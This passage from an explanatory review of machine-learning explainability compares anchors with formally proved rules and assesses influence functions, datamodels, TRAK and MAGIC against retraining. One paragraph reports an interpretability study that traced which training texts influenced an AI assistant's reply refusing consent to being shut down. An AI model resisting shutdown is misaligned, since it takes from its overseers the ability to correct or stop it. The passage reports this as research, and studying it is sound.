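Ribeiro and colleagues accept a rule if the prediction stays the same for at least 95% of the altered inputs that satisfy it. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) calls this share the rule's local sufficiency. Sufficiency comes in degrees and depends on the distribution the inputs come from. Suppose 4% of the bank's applicants have a past default and no guarantor. The rule "if income is high, approve" then has a precision of 96% and qualifies as an anchor. If a recession raises the 4% to 20%, the precision falls to 80%, although the model hasn't changed.

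Logicians ask for a rule with no exceptions. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives the usual definition. Let f be the model and x the input. A set S of features is sufficient if

f(z) = f(x) for every possible input z that has the same values as x on S.

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set of features that would no longer guarantee the prediction if any one of them were removed. (Abduction is reasoning from an observed result to facts that would account for it.) For the loan applicant with a high income, no default and no guarantor, the abductive explanation is the high income and no default. The definition doesn't involve probabilities, so a recession wouldn't change the explanation.

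### Finding a proved rule by deletion

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, compute abductive explanations with a deletion algorithm. The algorithm starts with all the features of the input, which together guarantee the prediction, and tries to delete them one at a time. For each feature, a solver looks for an input that has the same values for the other remaining features but gets a different prediction. The algorithm keeps the feature if the solver finds such an input and deletes it if the solver proves that none exists.

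For the loan applicant, the algorithm might first try to delete the high income. The solver finds a counterexample, a low earner with a clean record and no guarantor, so the high income stays. The algorithm then tries to delete the clean record. The solver finds a high earner with a default and no guarantor, so the clean record stays too. Finally, the algorithm tries to delete the missing guarantor. Every high earner with a clean record gets the loan, so no counterexample exists and the algorithm deletes that feature.

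One pass is enough because fixing more features can never break a guarantee. If dropping a feature breaks the guarantee at one step, dropping it later would too, because fewer features are fixed by then. The algorithm therefore needs only n queries for n features, although there are 2ⁿ possible sets. Precision lacks this property, because an extra condition can lower it.

The result can depend on the order of the deletions. For an applicant who has a high income, a clean record and a guarantor, the algorithm keeps either the clean record or the guarantor, whichever it tests second. If the order is fixed, it returns the same rule every time. The anchors algorithm, however, can return different rules for the same input on repeated runs, as Guidotti and colleagues found when they compared it with LORE. The deletion algorithm doesn't necessarily find the shortest sufficient set, which is harder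 to find.

Ignatiev and colleagues applied the method to boosted trees. In these models, many small decision trees each add a number to the score of one class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. Each path through a tree becomes a logical statement, such as "if the animal has feathers, the bird tree adds 0.2853". The solver receives all these statements, the candidate rule, and the statement that the model predicts some other class. If they can't all be true together, the rule has no counterexample.

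They illustrate this with a model that sorts animals into seven classes, using one tree per class and one question per tree. An animal that gives milk gets a mammal score of 0.3615, and the highest score any other class can reach is 0.2853, for a bird with feathers. So for a bear, the algorithm deletes everything except "gives milk".

### The pit viper and the toad

The same model classifies a pit viper as a reptile. The anchors algorithm explained this with the rule "if an animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins, predict reptile" (the record lists the snake as toothless). A toad in the same data set meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

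The anchor leaves out venom and the tail, the two features that separate the viper's scores from the toad's. The viper's venom raises its reptile score to 0.0290, and its tail lowers its amphibian score to −0.0547. The toad has neither, so it scores −0.0445 as a reptile and 0.0079 as an amphibian. Two of the anchor's four conditions, hair and teeth, concern features that the model never uses.

The proved rule has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. It doesn't require venom. A non-venomous animal that met these conditions would score only −0.0445 as a reptile, but no other class could score above −0.0537.

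### The audit of five data sets

Ignatiev and colleagues then trained boosted trees on five standard data sets, with 50 trees per class, and checked an anchor for every distinct record. They also checked LIME on each record. LIME gives weights instead of a rule, so they had it return as many features as a proved rule for that record contained, and tested whether those features were sufficient.

| Data set | Anchors with a counterexample | LIME feature sets with a counterexample | Average length of anchors | Average length of proved rules |
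| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income (adult) | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Rearrest (recidivism) | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending risk (compas) | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit (german) | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

LIME appears to do better than anchors on four data sets, but its feature sets were as long as the proved rules and usually longer than the anchors. A longer set leaves less room for exceptions. On the compas data, 20.6% of LIME's sets were sufficient but contained an unnecessary feature, compared with 1.7% of anchors.

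Anchors are short partly because of how the software searches for them. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), an analysis of anchors for text, notes that the default software looks for the shortest rule that reaches the precision threshold, although the definition requires the one with the highest coverage.

The audit is also very strict, because a single counterexample among all possible inputs fails a rule. An anchor with 99% precision therefore fails just as one with 50% precision does. On the German data, a typical anchor fixes about two of 21 features and leaves the other 19 free, so at least one exception is very likely. On the lending data, even the proved rules average only 1.4 conditions. Most of that model's decisions seem to depend on one or two features, so a short rule can capture them completely.

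The audit therefore shows that most anchors do not guarantee the prediction. This is consistent with Ribeiro and colleagues' definition, which allowed for exceptions from the start, but a reader might take "sufficient" to mean there are none.

### Counting the exceptions

A more informative test measures how often a rule fails. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) did this for anchors on three of the five data sets. It used binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all 1 or −1, because these are easy to convert into logical formulas. For each anchor, a model counter, a program that counts the solutions of a formula without listing them, then estimated how many possible inputs satisfy the rule and how many of those get the same prediction. The second number divided by the first is the rule's precision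 over all possible inputs.

On each data set, the anchors software reported an average precision of about 0.99 for the anchors of 300 randomly chosen inputs. The counted precision was much lower, and the gap remained when the count included only inputs close to the original, defined as those that differed from it in at most half of the features the rule left free.

| Data set | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, nearby inputs |
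| --- | --- | --- |
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Income | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Rearrest | 0.25 | 0.21 |

On the income data, a reported precision of 0.99 corresponds to a counted precision of about 0.65. Narodytska and colleagues conclude that the software's estimates are unrealistically high for several data sets.

However, the count gives every combination of feature values the same weight, while the anchors algorithm copies values from real records and so mostly tests common combinations. At the bank where 4% of applicants have a default and no guarantor, "if income is high, approve" has a sampled precision of 96%. Counting all combinations gives 75%, because one in four combinations of default and guarantor leads to a refusal. Both figures are correct, so a large gap can appear even when the sampling works perfectly.

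The count is still useful because it shows that the exceptions make up roughly a third of the combinations that a typical anchor covers on the income data. If the bank moved into a market where those combinations were common, its old anchors could fail often, and no one could tell this from their reported precision.

### Counterexamples that never occur

A defender of anchors can reply that many counterexamples describe impossible people, such as an unmarried husband, and that no user will apply the rule to one. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues tested this reply in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2023). They extracted regularities that held without exception in the training data, such as "if relationship is husband, then status is married". On held-out data, these regularities were more than 99% accurate on average. They then required the solver to find counterexamples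 that obeyed all of them.

They repeated this for 62 versions of 24 data sets and three types of model.

| Model | Anchors without a counterexample, all inputs | Anchors without a counterexample, impossible inputs excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision lists | 24.0% | 73.9% |
| Boosted trees | 13.9% | 73.0% |
| Binarized neural networks | 6.6% | 70.1% |

The reply is largely right, because most of the failures in the strict test came from inputs that conflict with patterns in the data. Figures such as 99.7% are therefore a poor guide to how often an anchor would mislead someone. In the 2018 experiments, anchors were right for nearly all the real test cases they covered.

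But between 26% and 30% of anchors still had a counterexample that fitted every extracted regularity. Some of these counterexamples may be unrealistic too, because the regularities involved at most five features and can't exclude every odd combination. Together, the regularities may also exclude some real people, even if each is 99% accurate, because each data set yielded almost 2,000 regularities on average. The toad is an actual record in the data, so it avoids both problems. An anchor is usually reliable for ordinary cases from the population that supplied its samples, but it can fail on real cases, and its precision doesn't identify which ones.

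Feature scores did better than anchors in one part of this test. Yu and colleagues treated all the features whose SHAP scores favoured the prediction as a rule. When they excluded impossible inputs, 92% to 95% of these rules had no counterexample, compared with 31% to 61% for LIME. But a rule that includes every favourable feature can be very long, and each added feature makes a counterexample less likely, so the result doesn't mean that SHAP identifies sufficient conditions.

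### What a proof costs

Proved rules are longer than anchors, averaging nine conditions on the German data compared with about two for anchors. A user can reduce an anchor's exceptions by raising the precision threshold, but State and colleagues found that this also made anchors longer and lowered their coverage.

Background knowledge can shorten a proved rule. Yu and colleagues describe a model that predicts a high income for a married salesman, and the proof uses his education, marital status, occupation and relationship. If every husband is married, the relationship implies the marital status, so the other three conditions are enough. They prove that any abductive explanation contains one that is valid under the background knowledge, so using that knowledge never requires a longer rule. The guarantee then depends on that knowledge being true, so the proof relies partly on data, as an anchor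 does.

A solver also needs the complete model, including every branch of every tree or every weight of the network. So an applicant who can only submit test applications couldn't prove anything about the bank's model without the bank's cooperation.

For small models, rules can be proved quickly enough that computing time is no reason to forgo proof. Yu and colleagues needed an average of 2 milliseconds per proved rule for decision lists, compared with 3.8 seconds per anchor. Proved rules took 0.08 seconds and anchors 0.35 seconds for boosted trees, while for binarized networks they took 0.2 and 11.4 seconds. Finding the shortest rule can be much slower. When Ignatiev and colleagues replaced faulty anchors on the German data with proved rules, the shortest rules took an average of 63 seconds each, compared with 8 seconds for rules that were only free of unnecessary conditions.

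The main limit is the size of the model. The largest binarized networks in these tests had hidden layers of 64, 32 and 24 neurons. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) describes exact methods as impractical for medium-sized and large models, especially deep networks with many inputs. The problem is NP-hard for many types of model, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows moderately with size.

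Linear models are an exception. Leaving a feature free can lower the score by at most a fixed amount, and these amounts add up. An algorithm can sort the features by that amount and free them, smallest first, until freeing another could reverse the decision. The features still fixed form the shortest possible proved rule, and finding it takes little longer than sorting. Fernandes and Rocha extended this to linear models that may decline to answer when a case is too close to call. On ten data sets, anchors were shorter than the shortest proved rules, which is possible only because anchors allow exceptions. For image networks and language models, where no such shortcut exists, sampled rules remain the practical option.

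### Anchors that contradict each other

Someone without access to the model can find faults in anchors by comparing them with one another. If two anchors lead to opposite predictions and some input satisfies both, at least one has an exception, because the model can make only one prediction for that input.

Such conflicts can arise for unusual inputs even when every anchor meets its precision threshold. Suppose that 96% of a bank's applicants have high incomes. The rule "if there is no past default, approve" then has a precision of 96%, and "if income is low, refuse" has a precision of 100%. An applicant with a low income and no past default satisfies the conditions of both rules.

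*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* measured how often anchors conflict. It computed anchors for every validation case, using the three data sets from the 2018 experiments and four types of model, then used a solver to search for an input that satisfied two anchors with opposite predictions. Across the twelve combinations of data set and model, the share of opposing pairs that conflicted ranged from 0.25%, for a random forest on the rearrest data, to 9.38%, for a logistic regression on the lending data. Because there are many pairs, even a small share can mean many conflicts. The 597 distinct anchors for the neural network on the income data had 3,212 conflicts among them.

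The researchers suggest that better models produce fewer conflicts, because logistic regression usually had the most and random forests the fewest. The lending data do not fit this well, because logistic regression had the highest rate of conflict there even though its test accuracy, 83.5%, was almost the same as the best model's. It also had only 50 distinct anchors, compared with 159 to 278 for the others. Fewer, broader rules overlap more, which may better explain the conflicts.

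As in the 2019 audit, a weakness of these figures is that some of the conflicts involve people who could not exist, because the solver excluded only direct contradictions, such as two different ages for one person. A user who sees one anchor may never notice a conflict, but someone who collects many to understand the whole model is likely to find some that conflict.

### What an imperfect rule reveals

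Feature scores don't guarantee that the highest-scoring features are sufficient for a prediction, and they can be a poor guide to which features are. In one example from Marques-Silva, a model with four yes-or-no features outputs 0 for a particular input, and the Shapley scores are −0.125, −0.333, 0.083 and 0. Two minimal sets of features guarantee this output: the first and second, or the second and fourth. The third feature is in neither set but scores 0.083, while the fourth is in one and scores 0. Marques-Silva concludes that Shapley values mislead people about which features matter. A defender could answer that they measure average contributions rather than sufficiency.

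Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, a paper later retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, apply one test to anchors, SHAP and gradients. It starts with a class F of models that might have produced the prediction, and an explanation is informative only if the models it leaves possible form a less flexible class. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity:

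Rₙ(F) is the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) that any f in F achieves, averaged over random inputs xᵢ and coin-flip labels σᵢ of +1 or −1.

A class with a high value can match almost any set of random labels. If the class can still do so after the explanation, the explanation has not restricted what the model might do on those inputs.

| Explanation | The model could be any decision tree | The tree's depth has a known limit |
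| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP scores | Not informative | Informative |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Not informative | Informative |
| Anchor with precision 1 | Informative | Informative |

The proofs for the first column use the fact that a tree of unlimited depth can have extremely small leaves, the regions in which its output is constant. If an anchor has a precision of 0.95, a deep enough tree can give any label to each input in any finite set inside the rule's region. The leaves containing those inputs can be so small that they hardly affect the precision, and the tree can then bring it to exactly 0.95 elsewhere in the region. If the precision is 1, no input in the region can have the opposite label. SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with the original, and small enough leaves can avoid all of those inputs.

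Gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes, follow the same pattern. They are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because someone could alter the function's slope at one point and leave the function almost unchanged everywhere else. They become informative if the slopes are limited in size and can't change too quickly. LIME approximates gradients, so Günther and colleagues expect many of their negative results to apply to it too.

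They conclude that users can't deduce anything tangible from these explanations unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. This is too strong for anchors. If a rule has a precision of 0.95, a new applicant drawn at random from those it covers has a 95% chance of getting the same decision, however complicated the model is. The theorem applies when someone picks the inputs first and asks whether a model consistent with the anchor could decide them differently. That is closer to the position of an applicant who wants to know whether the rule holds in their own case.

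That applicant can rely fully on the rule only if its precision is exactly 1, because even a precision of 0.99 allows exceptions. Sampling can establish a precision of 1 only by checking every input the rule covers, so except in very small problems, showing that an anchor is perfect requires a proof.

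## Do influence scores find the training data that mattered?

Leave-one-out retraining is the direct check on an influence score. Koh and Liang's estimates matched it well for a very small network. Researchers who repeated the comparison on larger networks mostly found much weaker agreement, and they disagreed about whether the estimates or the retraining test caused the mismatch.

### Why retraining is a noisy test

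Training a neural network involves chance. The initial parameters are random and so is the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected error of any prediction about retraining into two parts:

average of (prediction − result)² = (prediction − average result)² + variance of the result between runs.

A better attribution method can reduce the first part but not the second, because differences between two runs on the same training data do not come from the data.

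Random variation between training runs can be much larger than the effect of removing a single example. Suppose the bank's model is a neural network, and an applicant's approval probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. Removing one old loan from the training data lowers the average probability by 0.001. To estimate that effect with a standard error half its size, the bank would have to train about 3,200 models with the loan and 3,200 without it.

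Koh and Liang avoided much of this noise by continuing from the existing parameters instead of starting again. But a network that has not fully converged keeps changing when training continues, even if no data is removed. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, saw this on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. For each of two test images, they removed the 50 most influential training images, one at a time, and continued training for two more passes through the data. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was below 0.15. When they continued training for two passes with nothing removed, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679, a change that can easily hide the effect of removing a single training image.

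### Accuracy in wider and deeper networks

The ImageNet result is therefore weak evidence about influence functions. Basu and colleagues' smaller experiments are better evidence, especially those on iris flower data, where the networks were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained each network to convergence and picked the test flower with the highest loss. Then they retrained the network once for each example in the most influential sixth of the training set, leaving out that example. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical.

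For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered the correlation and increased the curvature of the loss. A linear estimate fails sooner when the loss curves sharply.

They then studied image networks, where they had to approximate the Hessian. The table gives Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss and lists the networks roughly from shallow to deep.

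| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The small CNN is essentially Koh and Liang's network, and it still does well. With weight decay, accuracy falls as the networks get deeper. The effect of weight decay is less clear, because it helped every network on MNIST, but three of the five on CIFAR-10 did better without it.

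Each figure comes from one test image and 40 training images, and with 40 points a correlation below about 0.31 could be due to chance. For the small CNN, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, and it dropped when the researchers replaced the most influential training examples with ones of low influence. Koh and Liang had tested their method where it works best, on the top-ranked examples for a misclassified image in a tiny network.

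### The reply: a different question

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) accept that influence estimates match retraining poorly in neural networks. They trace the mismatch to five sources and argue that only two are errors.

The other three are differences between what retraining computes and what the formula computes. Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum, while the formula covers only the neighbourhood of the existing model. Damping, the constant that Koh and Liang added to the curvature, keeps the estimated parameters close to the current ones. If the developer stopped training early, retraining mixes the effect of the removal with the effect of further training. The two real errors are the linear approximation and the inexact calculation of H⁻¹. In every neural network tested, from small classifiers to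 a two-layer language model, the three differences contributed more to the mismatch than the two errors did.

Bae and colleagues then wrote down the quantity that the formula does approximate, which they call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. If the trained model has parameters θₛ, the PBRF for removing example z is the θ that minimizes

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖².

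The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to their current values. D is a Bregman divergence, which is derived from the loss and measures the gap between two predictions. For the squared loss ½(x − θ)², D is half the squared difference between the old and new predictions and does not depend on the true labels. The second term favors a worse fit to z, and the third, which comes from damping, keeps the parameters near θₛ. The PBRF is the result of undoing the trained model's fit to one example while changing as little else as possible.

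A model fully trained on the four values 1, 2, 3 and 10 estimates their mean, 4. Suppose the developer stopped training early, when the estimate was 3, and wants to know the effect of the value 1. Removing it and training to the end gives 5, a change of 2, but half of that change would have happened with all four values present. The PBRF without damping is 3.67, a change of 0.67. The influence formula estimates a change of 0.5, which is reasonably close to the PBRF change but far from the change of 2 after retraining.

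Bae and colleagues tested this on MNIST by removing 20 random training examples, one at a time, and comparing the influence estimates with three measured results.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained model | PBRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
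| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

These are again Spearman correlations. With only 20 points they are imprecise, but the difference between the first and last columns is too large to be chance. The effects of retraining from scratch show no relationship with the influence estimates. Bae and colleagues report lower correlations for retraining than Basu and colleagues do, probably because randomly chosen examples have smaller effects than the top-ranked ones.

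The two groups also disagree about the cause. Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship with depth, and the linearization error they measured shrank as networks grew wider. Basu and colleagues' finding that the estimates often fail is therefore better supported than their explanation for it.

The reply justifies the calculation but gives up the claim that made influence functions attractive as explanations. An applicant who asks whether a clerk's typing error led the bank to refuse their loan wants to know what the bank would have decided without the error, and the PBRF doesn't show that. A developer looking for mislabelled records needs only a list worth checking, which Bae and colleagues show the PBRF can supply. Researchers have largely adopted their account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original form of influence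 functions performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a way to avoid its unrealistic assumptions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses PBRF-based scores to weight examples when steering a language model by adjusting its internal activations.

### Groups of examples

A single record rarely matters much, so a bank might prefer to know what would happen without all the loans from one branch. The simplest estimate adds up the influence of each loan. In the example with four values, removing the 3 should raise the mean by 0.25 and removing the 10 should lower it by 1.5, so removing both should lower it by 1.25. The mean actually falls by 2.5, from 4 to 1.5. The error is larger than for a single value because removing two of the four values takes away half of the curvature.

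In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Liang and two colleagues tested such sums on five data sets. For each data set, they built 1,700 groups, each with 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and chose them to make the approximation fail. The examples in a group shared a feature, clustered together, or all strongly influenced the same prediction. The sums usually understated the true effect, often by a lot, but ranking the groups by these sums gave nearly the same order as ranking them by true effect, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. This surprised the researchers, whose analysis shows that the ranking need not hold in general.

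A good ranking of influence is enough for some purposes. One study applied influence scores to a language data set written by paid crowdworkers and found that a worker's influence on the model was unrelated to how many examples the worker had written. This suggests paying for better examples rather than more of them.

*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) corrects the sum in two ways. First, it divides the sum by 1 − p, where p is the share of the data removed. This makes the estimate exact for the four values, since −1.25 divided by 1/2 is −2.5. Second, it adds a term that depends on how the group's average curvature differs from that of the full data set. This term is zero for the four values, which all have the same curvature, but it matters for a group of similar examples, because removing them flattens the loss in particular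 directions. In a test that removed half of the MNIST training data, the correction improved the correlation with retraining by more than 55%.

All of these successes are for logistic regression, where the loss has a single minimum. Basu and colleagues also tried a neural network with two hidden layers. Both the plain sum and the corrected version understated the effects, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

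### Datamodels: learning the effect of the data by experiment

If a formula can't predict the result of retraining, one alternative is to retrain many times and learn the pattern. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained networks on random subsets of a training set and recorded each network's output for one chosen input. They then fitted a linear regression from the subset to the output:

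predicted output = θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over the training examples i in the subset.

The weight θᵢ estimates how much example i contributes when present, and a penalty in the regression sets most weights to zero. For the loan applicant, a datamodel would give each old loan a weight, and the bank could predict the effect of leaving any group of loans out of training by subtracting their weights.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and used the same networks for every test image. Each network took 17 seconds to train, and a machine with eight graphics processors could train 40,000 a day. On new random halves, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the true outputs, which were averaged over 100 networks per subset to remove the noise between runs. A plain sum can therefore predict the average result of training a deep network, but it does not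 describe the behaviour of any one network.

Datamodels also found small sets of training images that a prediction depends on. For about half of 300 test images, removing a chosen set of 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough to make the networks misclassify the test image on average. For a fifth of them, fewer than 40 were enough. Ilyas and colleagues retrained without the chosen images and confirmed the misclassification in more than 90% of cases. Influence scores missed many of the training images that mattered most. Of the other selection methods tested, which included influence functions and TracIn, even the best had to remove more than 600 images per prediction to change the predictions for a fifth of the test images.

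### Grading a method on many subsets

The same idea gives a less noisy test than removing one example. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) call it the linear datamodeling score (LDS) in *TRAK*. An experimenter draws random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and records its output for a test example. The attribution method predicts each output by summing the scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and recorded outputs, averaged over test examples. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, and trained five models on each to average out some of the noise.

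The four values have six subsets of size two. The table compares the mean that influence scores predict for each with the true one.

| Values kept | Predicted mean | True mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| 1, 3 | 3.00 | 2.0 |
| 2, 3 | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| 1, 10 | 4.75 | 5.5 |
| 2, 10 | 5.00 | 6.0 |
| 3, 10 | 5.25 | 6.5 |

The LDS measures only ranking. Both columns have the same order, so the LDS is a perfect 1 even though every prediction is wrong by at least 0.75. The LDS is also computed over random subsets, so a method can score well and still rank the wrong example first.

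Datamodels do very well on this test but require an enormous number of training runs. Park and colleagues' own method, TRAK, needs far fewer. It treats the network as a linear function of its parameters near the trained model, which turns the problem into logistic regression with the network's gradients as the features. It shrinks each gradient to a short list φ by random projection, and calculates

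score(z, t) = φ(t)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × (1 − p(z)),

where Φ stacks the short lists for all training examples and p(z) is the probability the model gives to the correct label of z. This closely resembles the influence formula for logistic regression, with (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ in place of H⁻¹. TRAK then averages over several models trained on random subsets and sets the smallest scores to zero.

Averaging matters because it smooths out random differences between training runs. On CIFAR-10, TRAK's LDS was about 0.33 with checkpoints from five training runs and 0.36 with checkpoints from 100. Influence functions and TracIn did considerably worse. TRAK matched datamodels with a hundredth of the computation or less, but a rank correlation of 0.36 is modest for a method meant to identify which data were responsible for a prediction.

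### Influence in a 52-billion-parameter model

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. The largest model previously tried had 300 million. They used EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian using products of much smaller matrices, and reused each training gradient for dozens of queries.

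One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which the ship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models generalize more abstractly. They also found that influence was usually spread over many passages, which is evidence against the idea that models typically copy a few memorized texts. One surprising limit was that a passage's influence fell almost to zero if its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from those in the query.

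These findings are suggestive, but nobody retrained a 52-billion-parameter model to check them. Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates against the PBRF and left open how well the PBRF reflects what happens in training. They could search only a fraction of the training text, so they probably missed passages more influential than those they reported. They also computed influence for the pretrained model, although the assistant's reply came from a version that had been trained further.

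### Text that matches and text that caused

Searching the training data for the words in a language model's output is another way to connect the two, and it takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Allen Institute for AI's open models. The system keeps an alphabetical index of every position in the training text. For each position in a reply, one lookup finds the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the training data. The system keeps the longest and most unusual runs, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds, and anyone can use it on the institute's website.

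If the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a user can open web pages that contain those words and judge whether to trust them. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat these pages as the cause of the reply. Small changes to the text can also break an exact match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the system on program code with renamed variables. The system did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind a competing method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupts the match.

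An experiment by Park and colleagues shows that the texts that state a fact can differ greatly from the texts that cause a model to answer a question about it. They took mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, trained it further on short texts that state facts, and picked questions that it could answer only after this training. Three methods then ranked the texts for each question. BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, was the best at placing texts that state the fact near the top. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if such a text always comes first, was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for TRAK and 0.09 for TracIn.

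Then they removed the texts that each method had picked and trained again. Accuracy on the questions fell by 10% without BM25's picks and by 34% without TRAK's. Removing every text labelled as stating the fact lowered accuracy by only 12%, so the model must have learned many of the answers from somewhere else. Park and colleagues suggest that it may combine facts, such as the largest pyramid being in Giza and Giza being in Egypt, or pick up patterns of wording. For example, a text about Bulgarians could help a model learn to call a person from Korea "Korean".

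For a user who wants to check a claim, a search engine is a better tool than influence scores because the user needs a source that states the claim. A developer who wants to change the model's behaviour needs the training texts that caused it, and these may not mention the subject at all.

### Differentiating through the whole of training

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, comes closest to the original promise of influence functions. Besides changing the calculation, they fix the initial parameters and the order of the examples, and predict what this particular model would have done with different data rather than what an average new model would do. Fixing the setup removes the variance between runs, so perfect prediction is possible in principle.

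MAGIC also computes the influence function exactly instead of approximating it. A training run is a series of small updates, and each example's weight affects the updates that use it. MAGIC applies the chain rule backwards from the final output through every update and adds up the effect of each example's weight. The result is called a metagradient. This method doesn't require inverting a Hessian or assuming that training reached a minimum.

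A training run starts at θ = 0 and takes two steps, each moving θ a tenth of the way toward a training value. The first value is 10, which moves θ to 1, and the second is 2, which moves θ to 1.1. Without the 10, θ would end at 0.2, so the 10 contributed 0.9. Its initial effect was 1, but the second step reduced that by a tenth. A metagradient accounts for this reduction, while TracIn would score each step separately and leave it out.

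Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing a random 1% of the training data. For a small image network on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC also accurately predicted the size of the changes, which the LDS does not measure. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK, which averages over many training runs and was not designed to predict the results of a single run. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate when the researchers removed more data, up to 20%, because a metagradient is a linear approximation.

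The Gemma result concerns fine-tuning on instructions, not the much longer pretraining that gives a language model most of its knowledge. The fine-tuning also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. MAGIC also needs the training procedure to be smooth, so that a slight change in an example's weight doesn't change the outcome abruptly, and many standard procedures aren't smooth. One remedy is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

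The main obstacle to using MAGIC is computation, since each query takes three to five times as much as training the model once. That is manageable for one query on a small network, where MAGIC is much faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, but the total grows with every further query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the metagradients for many queries together. In robotics, where models and data sets are smaller, *GUILD* (2026) already uses MAGIC to estimate how each recorded demonstration affects a robot's performance on the task it has to learn.

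For large language models, the practical methods are still approximations. The dattri-LLM library from Liu and colleagues runs several of them, on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest earlier software, but speeding up a method doesn't make its scores more accurate. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model slightly towards and away from a text it has generated, and look for the training examples whose loss changes most. This beat earlier methods on the paper's measures of influence, but they still call finding the most influential data a "fundamental open problem".

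*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by whether it helps developers make pretraining decisions. It warns that the examples that have influenced a model most so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. MAGIC can't yet help with decisions on that scale because it needs three to five training runs per query. Explaining a single sentence from a large language model would take more compute than pretraining the model did.

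## Do people understand a model better with rules or examples?

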